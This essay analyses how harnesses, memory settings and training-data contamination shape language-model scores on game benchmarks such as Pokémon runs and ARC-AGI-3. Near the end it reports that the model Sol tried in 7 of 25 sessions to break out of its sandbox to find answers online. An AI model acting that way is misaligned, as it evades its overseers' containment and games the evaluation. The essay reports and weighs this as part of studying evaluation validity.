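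The boulder helper is the clearest case of task-specific engineering. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (dbreunig, 2025) notes that it exists for only one kind of puzzle in the game. But both helpers were copies of Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*. The model still had to work out where to push the boulders. Zhang had decided to use a specialist for boulders, much as a MineRL team decided to use one for digging stone.

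In a list of questions and answers, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang says he does not consider the map cheating, because people naturally build mental maps as they play and current models could not. This is a fair reason to supply a map if the aim is to see the rest of the game, but with the map supplied, the run did not test whether Gemini could keep track of where it had been.

Zhang also writes that he intervened during the first run to improve Gemini's general reasoning, and that he gave only one specific hint, which was to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, describes a second hint. When Gemini was stuck in a maze, Zhang told it to stay on a particular floor and solve it. Gemini left the floor anyway, so the instruction probably did not help. Still, if a developer who is trying to be open can leave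 out a hint, outsiders will have trouble working out exactly how much help a model had.

### Why nobody could rank the runs

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* attributes much of Gemini's large apparent lead in 2025 to its text labels and map. At one point Gemini's run stood at about 68,000 actions and Claude's at about 215,000. An acquaintance of the post's author tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in his own harness and found the differences between them fairly subtle. *Research Notes* describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, and adding a tool that let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map. The tool brought an immediate but marginal benefit, and Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center.

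The units of measurement differed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. A model that presses one button at a time needs 12 steps to walk 12 squares, while a model that uses a route finder may need one. Hours depend on how fast the model replies as well as on how well it plays. Zhang's first run with Gemini took more than 800 hours, but he was still developing the harness at the time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in the later, 406-hour run came from Gemini.

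Karten and colleagues conclude that these runs mixed the effects of the model and the harness too thoroughly for any meaningful comparison. They note that the runs differed in games, harnesses and measures of success. They ask, for example, whether it was better for Gemini 3 Pro to finish in 173 hours or for Claude Opus 4.6 to reach Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game.

Comparing Claude with earlier versions of Claude is somewhat easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, less than halfway through the game. Claude finished Pokémon Red in 2026, and according to a LessWrong discussion, *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the harness had become weaker in several ways by then. It no longer included the critic or the hints about the graphics, and the prompt contained less advice. Progress with less help is good evidence that the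 model improved. However, not every change supports that conclusion, since the harness had also stopped limiting Claude's notes and button presses, which it had done to prevent mistakes.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that the model had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, "with vision alone". If so, the harness no longer supplied a map, a route finder or data from the game's memory. But qingze complains in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* that Anthropic published no code for its "minimal" harness and did not disclose the number of steps, the cost or how many attempts it made. That last figure matters because one success in one attempt is much stronger evidence than one in fifty.

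### One harness for five models

The obvious remedy is to put every model in the same harness, as Karten and colleagues did for the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. Their harness includes a route finder, a tool for looking up knowledge, and separate helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking objectives. The game runs in real time, so a model loses time when it reasons slowly.

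Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, and GPT-5.2 came in between. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes. The differences between models can't come from one having a better map than another, but they may depend on the harness. A model that works well with many small helpers has an advantage here that it might not have in a different harness.

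The harness mattered at least as much as the model. Without one, the models made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, general harnesses sold for programming, also failed to keep the models on track over thousands of decisions. In a contest on the same route, the best team that relied on a language model in a harness finished in 1 hour 29 minutes, well ahead of all five models in the organisers' harness.

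The winning team's player finished the route in 40 minutes. The team had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each one, then trained neural networks to imitate and improve on the scripts. Because the networks were trained on this particular route, their time is no guide to how they would do in another game.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

A model playing without the harness's help can still use what it read about the game in training. Early in Pokémon FireRed, the player has to deliver an item called Oak's Parcel. When qingze ran Fable 5 on the game, the model wrote the item's name in its notes 141 turns before the game first showed it, so it must have known the name from its training.

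This shows that Fable 5 remembered something about the game, but not how much that helped. In a second article, *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze guesses, without measuring it, that half of the model's fluency comes from memorised walkthroughs. qingze also runs the same model and harness on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, the Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game, released in January 2026. A walkthrough of *FireRed* is little use there because the story is different. General knowledge of Pokémon, such as that water attacks are strong against fire, should still help. The change of game therefore separates knowledge of one game's plot from knowledge of the series.

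Scrambling names, as the Stanford organisers did, would also remove some of the second kind of knowledge, but this is harder to do in a video game, where a model may recognise the pictures.

### lmgame-Bench, with and without the harness

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known games, and measured what its harness added. A perception module turns the picture into text, for example "Box at (2,3)". A memory module stores recent moves, along with lessons about what went wrong. The table shows average scores without and then with the harness:

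| Player | Sokoban | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 → 8 | 31 → 42 | 128 → 128 | 106 → 647 | 8 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 → 4.3 | 12 → 23 | 121 → 117 | 177 → 416 | 8 → 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 13 → 16 | 114 → 113 | 126 → 484 | 3 → 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 15 → 14 | 70 → 107 | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 |
| Random play | 0 | 10 | 100 | 117 | 0 |

The harness raised the share of runs that beat random play from 60% to 87%. In Candy Crush, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without the harness, but o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook it when the harness was added. The o3 scores come from a single run, so small differences involving o3 mean little.

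The perception and memory modules helped in different games. In Sokoban, o4-mini went from 1.3 to 5.3 with the perception module and gained nothing from the memory module. It could apparently plan well enough to score higher than 1.3, but had trouble reading the picture. In 2048, GPT-4o improved from 70 to 107 with memory alone and hardly at all with perception alone.

That second gain is hard to credit to GPT-4o, because o3, the strongest model in the test, wrote the lessons that the memory module stored. Even with those lessons, GPT-4o ended up only slightly above random play. The researchers also put advice into the prompts. One of their starting prompts for 2048 recommends keeping the highest tile in a corner, which is the first thing most human guides to the game teach. They then used software to rewrite the prompts to raise game scores. This made the results depend less on who had written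 the first draft, but it also tuned the prompts to the test.

The researchers tested whether models had memorised material from two of the games. For Super Mario Bros., they shuffled ten images from the first level and asked six models to put them in order. The best model got about 31% right, compared with 9% by chance. Success at this task did not reliably predict success in the game.

Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama whose full script is online, gave a different result. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from two cases, then compared the text with the real script. The models whose text was most similar also tended to do better in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. This suggests that memorisation helped, although a more capable model might be better at both tasks.

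*lmgame-Bench* then replaced the names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the text, and told the models to forget the game and reason from the evidence. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 in a subset of six models, although the paper reports that it disappeared. With so few models, a correlation of 0.62 is not statistically significant. The changes may have reduced the advantage of remembering the script, but we can't conclude from these data that they eliminated it.

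The researchers argue that the remaining games have too many possible positions for a model to have memorised them. That rules out recalling the right move, but a model could still have learned the advice about corners.

### Familiar games or newly generated ones?

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, has language models play each other at established games, first chess and later also poker. The models play under common conditions, so a better private harness should not decide the match, and the difficulty rises as the opponents improve. But the design does little to control for training data, since people have written extensively about both games. Karten and colleagues cite the platform as evidence that language models still lag behind programs specialised for a game.

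*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and generates new games from popular ones. The researchers began with 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 games from the Steam store, and kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and high ratings. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select suitable games, with criteria such as whether a person could play them in a few minutes without special knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a JavaScript version of each. Automatic tests caught some of the bugs, and the researchers played the games and asked for further changes. Each finished game took about half an hour to make. They made 100, published ten and kept the others private.

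Each of 106 people played ten of the games, with two minutes per game. Seven models played all the games in the same harness, which paused the game every second, sent the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for the next second's actions.

The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. All seven models took at least 12 times as long as people. The models did worst in games that depended on memory, planning or working out unstated rules. They did about as badly in games that need little speed or coordination, so slow reactions do not seem to explain the gap.

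The 8.5% figure depends on how Ying and colleagues averaged the scores. They set the human median to 100 in each game, raised any score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which gives failures a lot of weight. For example, a model that scores 1 in 40 games and 30 in the other 60 has a geometric mean of 30<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 7.7, but an ordinary average of 18.4. The actual results were close to this example, as the models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and typically reached 10–30% of the human level in the rest.

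The models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so their scores are a poor guide to how models of December 2026 would perform. The method should stay useful for longer, because the researchers can keep making games. The programs are new, but the games are based on existing ones. People who compared clips rated the mechanics of the copies 86 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, against 17 for unrelated games. A model that has read about the original could therefore have an advantage, as could a person who has played it.

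### A model writes the rules and a search plays

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) use a language model in a way the Stanford competitors would have recognised. They have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a forward model of the game, then choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search instead of asking Gemini for them.

Gemini receives the rules in English and records of five games played with random moves. It writes a Python program with functions that list the legal actions, compute the next state, identify whose turn it is, and return each player's observations and reward. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes these functions for a later version of the method. The software checks the program against every step of the recorded games. If a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and tries again,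 up to 500 times. For games with hidden information, Gemini also writes a function that guesses what the player can't see, such as the opponent's cards.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games. Six were known: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, Leduc poker (a tiny form of poker), gin rummy and a bargaining game. They invented the other four:

- Generalized tic-tac-toe, with four in a row on a 6 × 6 board.
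- Generalized chess, on a 5 × 5 board with pieces that move in unfamiliar ways, much like Pell's chess-like games.
- Quadranto, in which two players hunt each other on a grid and know only which quarter the other is in.
- Hand of War, a card game.

The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. A second opponent used the same kind of search with the true rules. For the games without hidden information, the results over 200 games against each were:

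| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins and losses against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0–0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97–103 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15–185 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Generalized chess | 200 | 189 | 67–60 |

All the remaining games were draws, except for 17 losses to Gemini in generalized tic-tac-toe.

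The paper's main result is that the method beat or matched Gemini in nine games out of ten. But a player forfeits by making an illegal move, and the software did not give players a list of legal moves. All of the method's wins in backgammon and nearly all of its wins in generalized chess were forfeits by Gemini. These wins show that Gemini could not reliably name a legal move, but not that the search had a better strategy. The results in Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are much better evidence of stronger play. Giving Gemini a list of legal moves would have been a simple way to separate better strategy from fewer illegal moves.

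The program's one clear defeat was in Hand of War, where it lost 118 of 200 games to Gemini, 50 of them by forfeit. It also lost more often than it won against a player making random moves. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited almost every game, but the program Gemini had written got only about three quarters of the test steps right and forfeited 94% of its games against a search player using the true rules.

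### Who deserves the credit?

In Connect Four and generalized chess, the search did about as well with Gemini's program as with the true rules. Gemini had therefore translated the rules from English to code almost perfectly, and the strength of play came from the search, since Gemini's program contained no strategy. Lehrach and colleagues also had Gemini write evaluation functions, which Shannon had written by hand, but these improved play in only two games, generalized tic-tac-toe and bargaining.

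Backgammon shows that a nearly correct translation may not be enough for good play. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won in any of these five games, but by their own figures the program won 15 times at backgammon and lost 185 times. It had predicted only about one in 1,500 test steps incorrectly. A search that plays 1,000 simulations before each move looks at far more steps than that, so rare errors could mislead it regularly, though the paper does not establish that they caused the losses. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy on randomly played games does not guarantee good play. For example, five random games of chess might never include castling, in which case a program that got castling wrong could still pass every test based on them.

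People supplied the search method, the list of functions Gemini had to write and the English rules. The first two are the same for every game, so they count as general engineering, as a Stanford team's rule engine does. The rules are less neutral, because the backgammon description includes a section on strategy and the bargaining description is mostly negotiating advice. Both sides received the same text, so the advice does not explain who won.

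Lehrach and colleagues invented the four new games for the experiment, so Gemini could not have seen source code for them on the internet during training. The combined system still played generalized tic-tac-toe and Quadranto well. This is evidence of generality for the system as a whole rather than for either part alone, since Gemini often could not follow the rules it had just read, and the search could not have read them.

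## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores, 2026

Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini the rules of every game it played. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games, without giving players the rules. The player has to discover what the objects on the screen are, what its own actions do and how to win. Researchers in general game playing had proposed withholding the rules long before. Doing so reopens the question of who decides what the player sees and remembers, which GDL had mostly settled. For a language model, the person who writes the harness decides, and in 2026 those decisions changed scores on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of percentage points.

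### Games without instructions

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing happens between actions, so thinking slowly doesn't put a model at a disadvantage. In FT09, one of the public games, some tiles carry a small pattern. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* explains that the pattern marks which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to work out this rule.

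According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers kept out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character code instead of a name, because a name could give away the goal. The designers assumed only that the player understands objects, simple geometry and basic physics, and can recognise when something on the screen is pursuing a goal.

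About ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that most people can solve each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games, of which 145 (42%) were finished. All ten people who tried R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35.

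The Foundation divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak. The other 55 are fully private and are used in a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so a score means little unless the reader knows which set it came from.

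### How the scoring works

A player earns points for finishing levels in few actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

The Foundation sets the human figure at the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. If the median is 12 actions and the model takes 18, the model scores (12/18)<sup>2</sup>, or 44%. With 24 actions it would score 25%. A model that beats the human figure can score up to 115% on a level, and one that does not finish the level scores zero. In official tests, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median number of actions, when finishing the level would score only 4%.

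Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a model matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes 18 actions instead of 12 on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.44) / 15, or about 52%. The total score is the average over all games.

Because of the squaring, a model that solves the same levels with 42% fewer actions triples its score, as long as it stays below the cap. A tripled score does not necessarily mean that the model understood three times as many games. The scoring also counts only moves in the real game, so a model can reason for an hour before it moves, or try a thousand plans in a simulator it has written, without lowering its score.

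A score of 100% is well above what a typical person gets, because the human figure for each level is based only on people who completed it. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Foundation changed the formula in April. The original formula used the second-best human on each level, which made scores depend too much on one person's luck, and capped each level at 100%. The change raised scores by about half a point, which was enough to reorder the models at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the original results, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third at 0.25%. In the April technical report, Opus 4.6 leads on the semi-private set with 0.50%, and Gemini has 0.40%. The order meant very little because all of these models had failed almost completely.

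### Why the Foundation did not want harnesses

The technical report describes two kinds of overfitting that the official leaderboard should discourage. Task-specific overfitting happens when developers who know the public games prepare a system and test it on those games. To show how easy this is, the Foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting happens when developers prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on thousands of imitations of them or choosing its tools by hand.

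The Foundation therefore decided to give every model the same short prompt and no tools, and to leave public scores off the official board. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn. The report compares the model to a person who walks into the testing centre unprepared. It argues that future general systems will not need task-specific outside help, and that the benchmark should not measure how much human intelligence went into a harness. With these rules, the Foundation is trying to test what Chollet called developer-aware generalization.

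ARC Prize lists results from other harnesses on a separate board, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Entries must be general-purpose and reproducible, but entrants report their own scores on the public games, and ARC Prize rarely checks them.

The report supports this policy with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses for three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, before they had access to the others. The Foundation then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. Opus 4.6's jump from 0.0% to 97.1%, mentioned earlier, came on a variant of TR87 with a harness from Duke University. On BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The report concludes that how well such harnesses perform on games their makers have seen does not carry over to new games.

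The example is poor support for that conclusion, because TR87 was not one of the three games either. The harness carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and not at all to BP35. BP35 may have been too hard, since it is one of the games that people finish least often, while half of those who tried TR87 finished it. The report says the Duke harness lets the model run Python code to search and reorganise the record of its past actions, which does not sound specific to three games. The experiment does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to play TR87, and that something other than perception had kept its score at zero without the harness.

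### Two settings triple a score

Official scores rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced a record of 1.5% on the semi-private set and noted that the Foundation had reworded its prompt to invite models to carry useful context forward. On 9 July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set and 13.3% on the public one. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model on 24 July, though the model was tested at just one reasoning setting because time was short.

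OpenAI thought its result was strange for a model that could finish Pokémon FireRed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to the way the official harness handled memory. Sol thinks in private messages before it replies, and the harness discarded these after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

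A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only 42 screens would fit within that limit. The sixth level of VC33 takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before it reached the end.

OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with two settings already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. One, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning messages in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises the old part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both settings, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

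OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. It did not report a score for each setting alone, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction. But neither setting contains any information about the games, and both existed before OpenAI looked into the benchmark.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation replied that it uses the same approach for every provider, without custom settings, to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed over whether the Foundation had connected to OpenAI's models through an outdated interface that lacked newer features. It was also unclear whether Sol had overtaken Opus 5, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder semi-private ones.

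### What the harnesses contain

Outside developers went much further than OpenAI. Four runs of Sol on the same 25 public games show how far the score depends on the harness:

| Harness | What it gives the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official, July | The prompt, recent moves and the model's notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Its earlier reasoning, and summaries of older events | 38.3% |
| Jeremy Berman's | General programming tools and a log of the game | 73.7% |
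| Schema | A method for investigating the game | 95.4% |

The comparison is rough because the runs used different reasoning settings and only the first score is official. Still, OpenAI's harness adds only memory, and it accounts for less than a third of the gap between 13.3% and 95.4%.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that prescribes how models should think by having them "play like physicists". The model decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything it has observed, and uses it to plan moves before making them. An earlier harness of this kind reached 58.1% on the public set with GPT-5.5, according to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026).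 GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% in the official harness.

Schema's best result was 98.98%, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Zeng and colleagues ran every game with Opus 4.8, reran those that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They did the same for Sol, using a higher reasoning setting for the reruns. This raises the average even if the second attempt is no more likely to score well than the first. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game. One attempt averages 75, but rerunning every 60 and keeping the better result raises the average to 82.5. The rule can't explain a jump from 13% to 95%, but it makes the last few points hard to interpret.

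A method of inquiry is more general than a strategy for one game. Schema's method should work in any game, including future ones, whose rules a program can express and whose results a player can observe. But people chose it with the ARC-AGI-3 games in mind, much as YOLOBOT's makers decided which differences between GVGAI games mattered. It would count as domain-specific overfitting by the technical report's standard.

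Some developers let the model work out its own method. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and rewrites its own prompt as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon, it started with no memory and no handmade tools.

Knowledge of particular games is easier to judge. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4% on the same games using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Although no person wrote the manuals, they made the games familiar to Gemini, so its score is not evidence that it could have discovered the rules itself. The Foundation's replay harness is an extreme example of giving a model knowledge of particular games.

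Headlines about such results often omit the facts a reader most needs, such as which set was used and what kind of help the agent received. Both are missing from the title *NVIDIA AVO reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3*, which is in the reference list of *Kepler* (2026), a paper on another harness.

### Berman's minimal set-up

A stronger model turned out to be able to do much of these harnesses' work itself. In August the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 the coding program Claude Code, one command for acting in the game and a log of the game so far. *Kepler* lists his software, arc-code, as an 11-line scaffold. Berman wrote no code specific to ARC-AGI-3 and did not ask the model to build a simulator or any other tool.

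Opus 5 finished 24 of the 25 public games and scored 96.2%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). With two attempts per game, the score was 99.3%. The model wrote 269 programs during the run, totaling about 12,700 lines of code. For every game, it wrote a parser to turn the raw grid into something easier to work with. It also wrote a search function for 23 games and a working simulator for nine. It kept no tools from one game to the next. The run cost $540.

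Schema instructed its models to write the rules as a program. Opus 5 did this selectively and without being prompted, in about a third of the games. This shifts credit for the method from the harness to the model. In its headline, 凤凰网 concludes that the harness is becoming a rope that ties up the model.

That conclusion needs some qualification. The 11 lines rely on plenty of human engineering, because they sit on top of Claude Code, a large product that Anthropic built to help models write and run software. ARC-AGI-3's small grids, turns and exact rules also suit a programmer. Karten and colleagues had found that Claude Code and similar products failed to keep models on track in Pokémon Emerald, which runs in real time.

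The set-up was also less effective with another model, Sol. Berman gave Sol the same command and log, with Codex in place of Claude Code, and it scored 73.7% using about three times as many actions as Opus 5. Sol reached 95.4% with Schema, so a prescribed method may still have helped it, though Schema's reruns account for some of the difference. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) found mixed effects from requiring older OpenAI models to write such programs. Kai (2026), in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*, tried to match Berman's result with a prescribed working loop and won 18 of the 25 games. This is only anecdotal, but it is another case where more instructions did not produce a better result.

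In 7 of its 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it ran) to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did. The attempts failed because the sandbox had no internet connection. With one, Sol might have found the Foundation's published recordings of human players, and its score would then have measured the players' work. A model released in July may also have seen material about the public games in training. Opus 5 wrote a great deal of code to explore the games, which is evidence against simple recall but doesn't rule it out.

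A light harness can still perform well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research in which a model kept its history in an external log and looked up only what it needed. This setup scored similarly to Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (the units of text that providers charge for).

### Small models on hidden games

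The Kaggle contest is a better check on overfitting to the public games, because entrants compete on a hidden set. Its leading entries run small models locally instead of calling a company's largest model. Tufa Labs' entry, The Duck, won ARC Prize's first milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June. The Duck uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs reported that handmade tools made the model perform worse, and that the gains came from letting it see images and from better base models.

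The Duck deletes its oldest messages when its context is full, as the official harness did when it tested Sol. A team that wanted to win accepted this forgetting, but that does not show it is harmless, since nobody reported how The Duck would perform with compaction.

The runner-up, Reki, contains a clearer piece of domain knowledge. When it clicks to explore, it prefers small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons. This preference isn't tailored to any particular game, but it relies on how people tend to design puzzle games. The third entry, forge, has extra machinery for generating several possible moves and choosing among them, but its best run had all of that machinery switched off. Its maker also warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. That warning applies to nearly every score from an outside harness, including those of Schema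 and Berman.

StochasticGoose, the program that won a preview contest in 2025, scored 12.6% on three hidden games with very little understanding of them. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those first. The large language models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, although on a different, larger set of games.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

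By September the Foundation was reporting scores under two official harnesses, both defined in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed in July.

The Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in both on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

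| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each harness and come from different effort settings. At the same effort setting, the adapter added between 36 and 60 points and made the test cheaper every time. The Next Web reported that on the games Astra finished in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

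Astra's score depended heavily on how much it thought in the Standard harness, but effort made almost no difference in the adapter. This fits what OpenAI had seen with Sol, which had to reinterpret the game on every turn when it could not remember its earlier reasoning. Thinking harder on each turn can partly make up for losing that reasoning.

Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve in that run, so the way the adapter handles the rest of the conversation probably matters too. The Foundation has not published a test of each part alone.

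Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, since both scores came from the Standard harness. Many reports instead measured progress by comparing Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, and The Next Web admits that it did so too. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large improvement in eight weeks, on the same set of games and without the adapter.

Newer models score at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November, and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November. Smaller or less advanced models score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 is listed at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% in October, and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% in September.

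The page gives one score per model and does not name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter run and not the Standard one. A reader who compares that figure with Grok's 10.05% can't tell whether both models had the same kind of memory. The Foundation created its standard test to avoid this problem.

### Does a standard harness isolate the model?

The case for a standard harness is strongest when each company would otherwise design its own. OpenAI and Anthropic could each tune the software for their own models, and the ranking would then partly reflect which company had better engineers or had spent more time on this benchmark. A fixed prompt removes that advantage and makes results from different months comparable, so the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is good evidence that OpenAI's models improved.

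The same harness can affect models differently. OpenAI trained Sol to think in private and keep its thoughts. A model trained to write out its plans in each reply would lose much less when the harness discarded everything except the replies. The standard test therefore measures both how well a model learns a new game and how well it copes without a kind of memory that it may have in ordinary use, and a low score doesn't show which ability the model lacks.

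The harness also weakens the comparison with people. The Foundation writes that humans and models received identical information and that neither had an advantage, but this is true only of the instructions. A person who worked out on the third move that the blue square was a door still remembered it on the fourth, while Sol had to work it out again unless it had left itself a note. If the comparison is with people visiting the testing centre for the first time, the model should also be allowed to remember what it has worked out.

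Writing good notes is useful in any long task, but it is a narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game, which is what the Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure. Arguably, a capable system should still notice that its thoughts disappear and write better notes, since the prompt makes clear what will carry over. Astra, which developed its own shorthand for keeping track of a game, did far better in these conditions than Sol.

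The Standard harness was a handicap for that purpose. It blocked game-specific help, as the Foundation intended, but it also removed something that contained no such help. The Provider Adapter comes closer to the original aim, though it is less uniform.

### Does memory count as human help?

In one sense it does. People designed retained reasoning and compaction, and the same model scores much higher with them. OpenAI also turned to these settings after studying how Sol failed on this benchmark. The technical report counts even choosing tools with ARC-AGI-3 in mind as a possible form of overfitting.

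But people designed every part of the model as well, so the settings' origin doesn't settle whether they are task-specific engineering. Memory of this kind is not, because it adds no knowledge of the games. A compaction routine contains no information that a level has a door or that clicking a tile changes its neighbours, and everything it passes on comes from the model's own play. OpenAI had also introduced both settings for other work, such as writing software, and they helped on 55 semi-private games that the settings' designers had not prepared for.

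The answer would change if a company tuned its compaction on games like these. The routine might learn to keep the positions of coloured shapes and drop everything else, and it would then contain knowledge of the benchmark while still being called general. To an outsider, it would look the same as an untuned routine. The adapter's score is more convincing than one from a private harness would be, because the Foundation ran the test itself and the settings are part of a public product, but neither fact rules out such tuning.

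The technical report predicted that the line between model and harness would move as the best general ideas passed from outside developers into companies' own software and finally into the models. Users first prompted models to reason step by step, and companies later trained their models to do it. Similarly, Opus 5 wrote its own simulators, something developers had previously told models to do. Help that counts as part of the harness one year may be part of the model the next, and a ban on harnesses would then no longer affect it.

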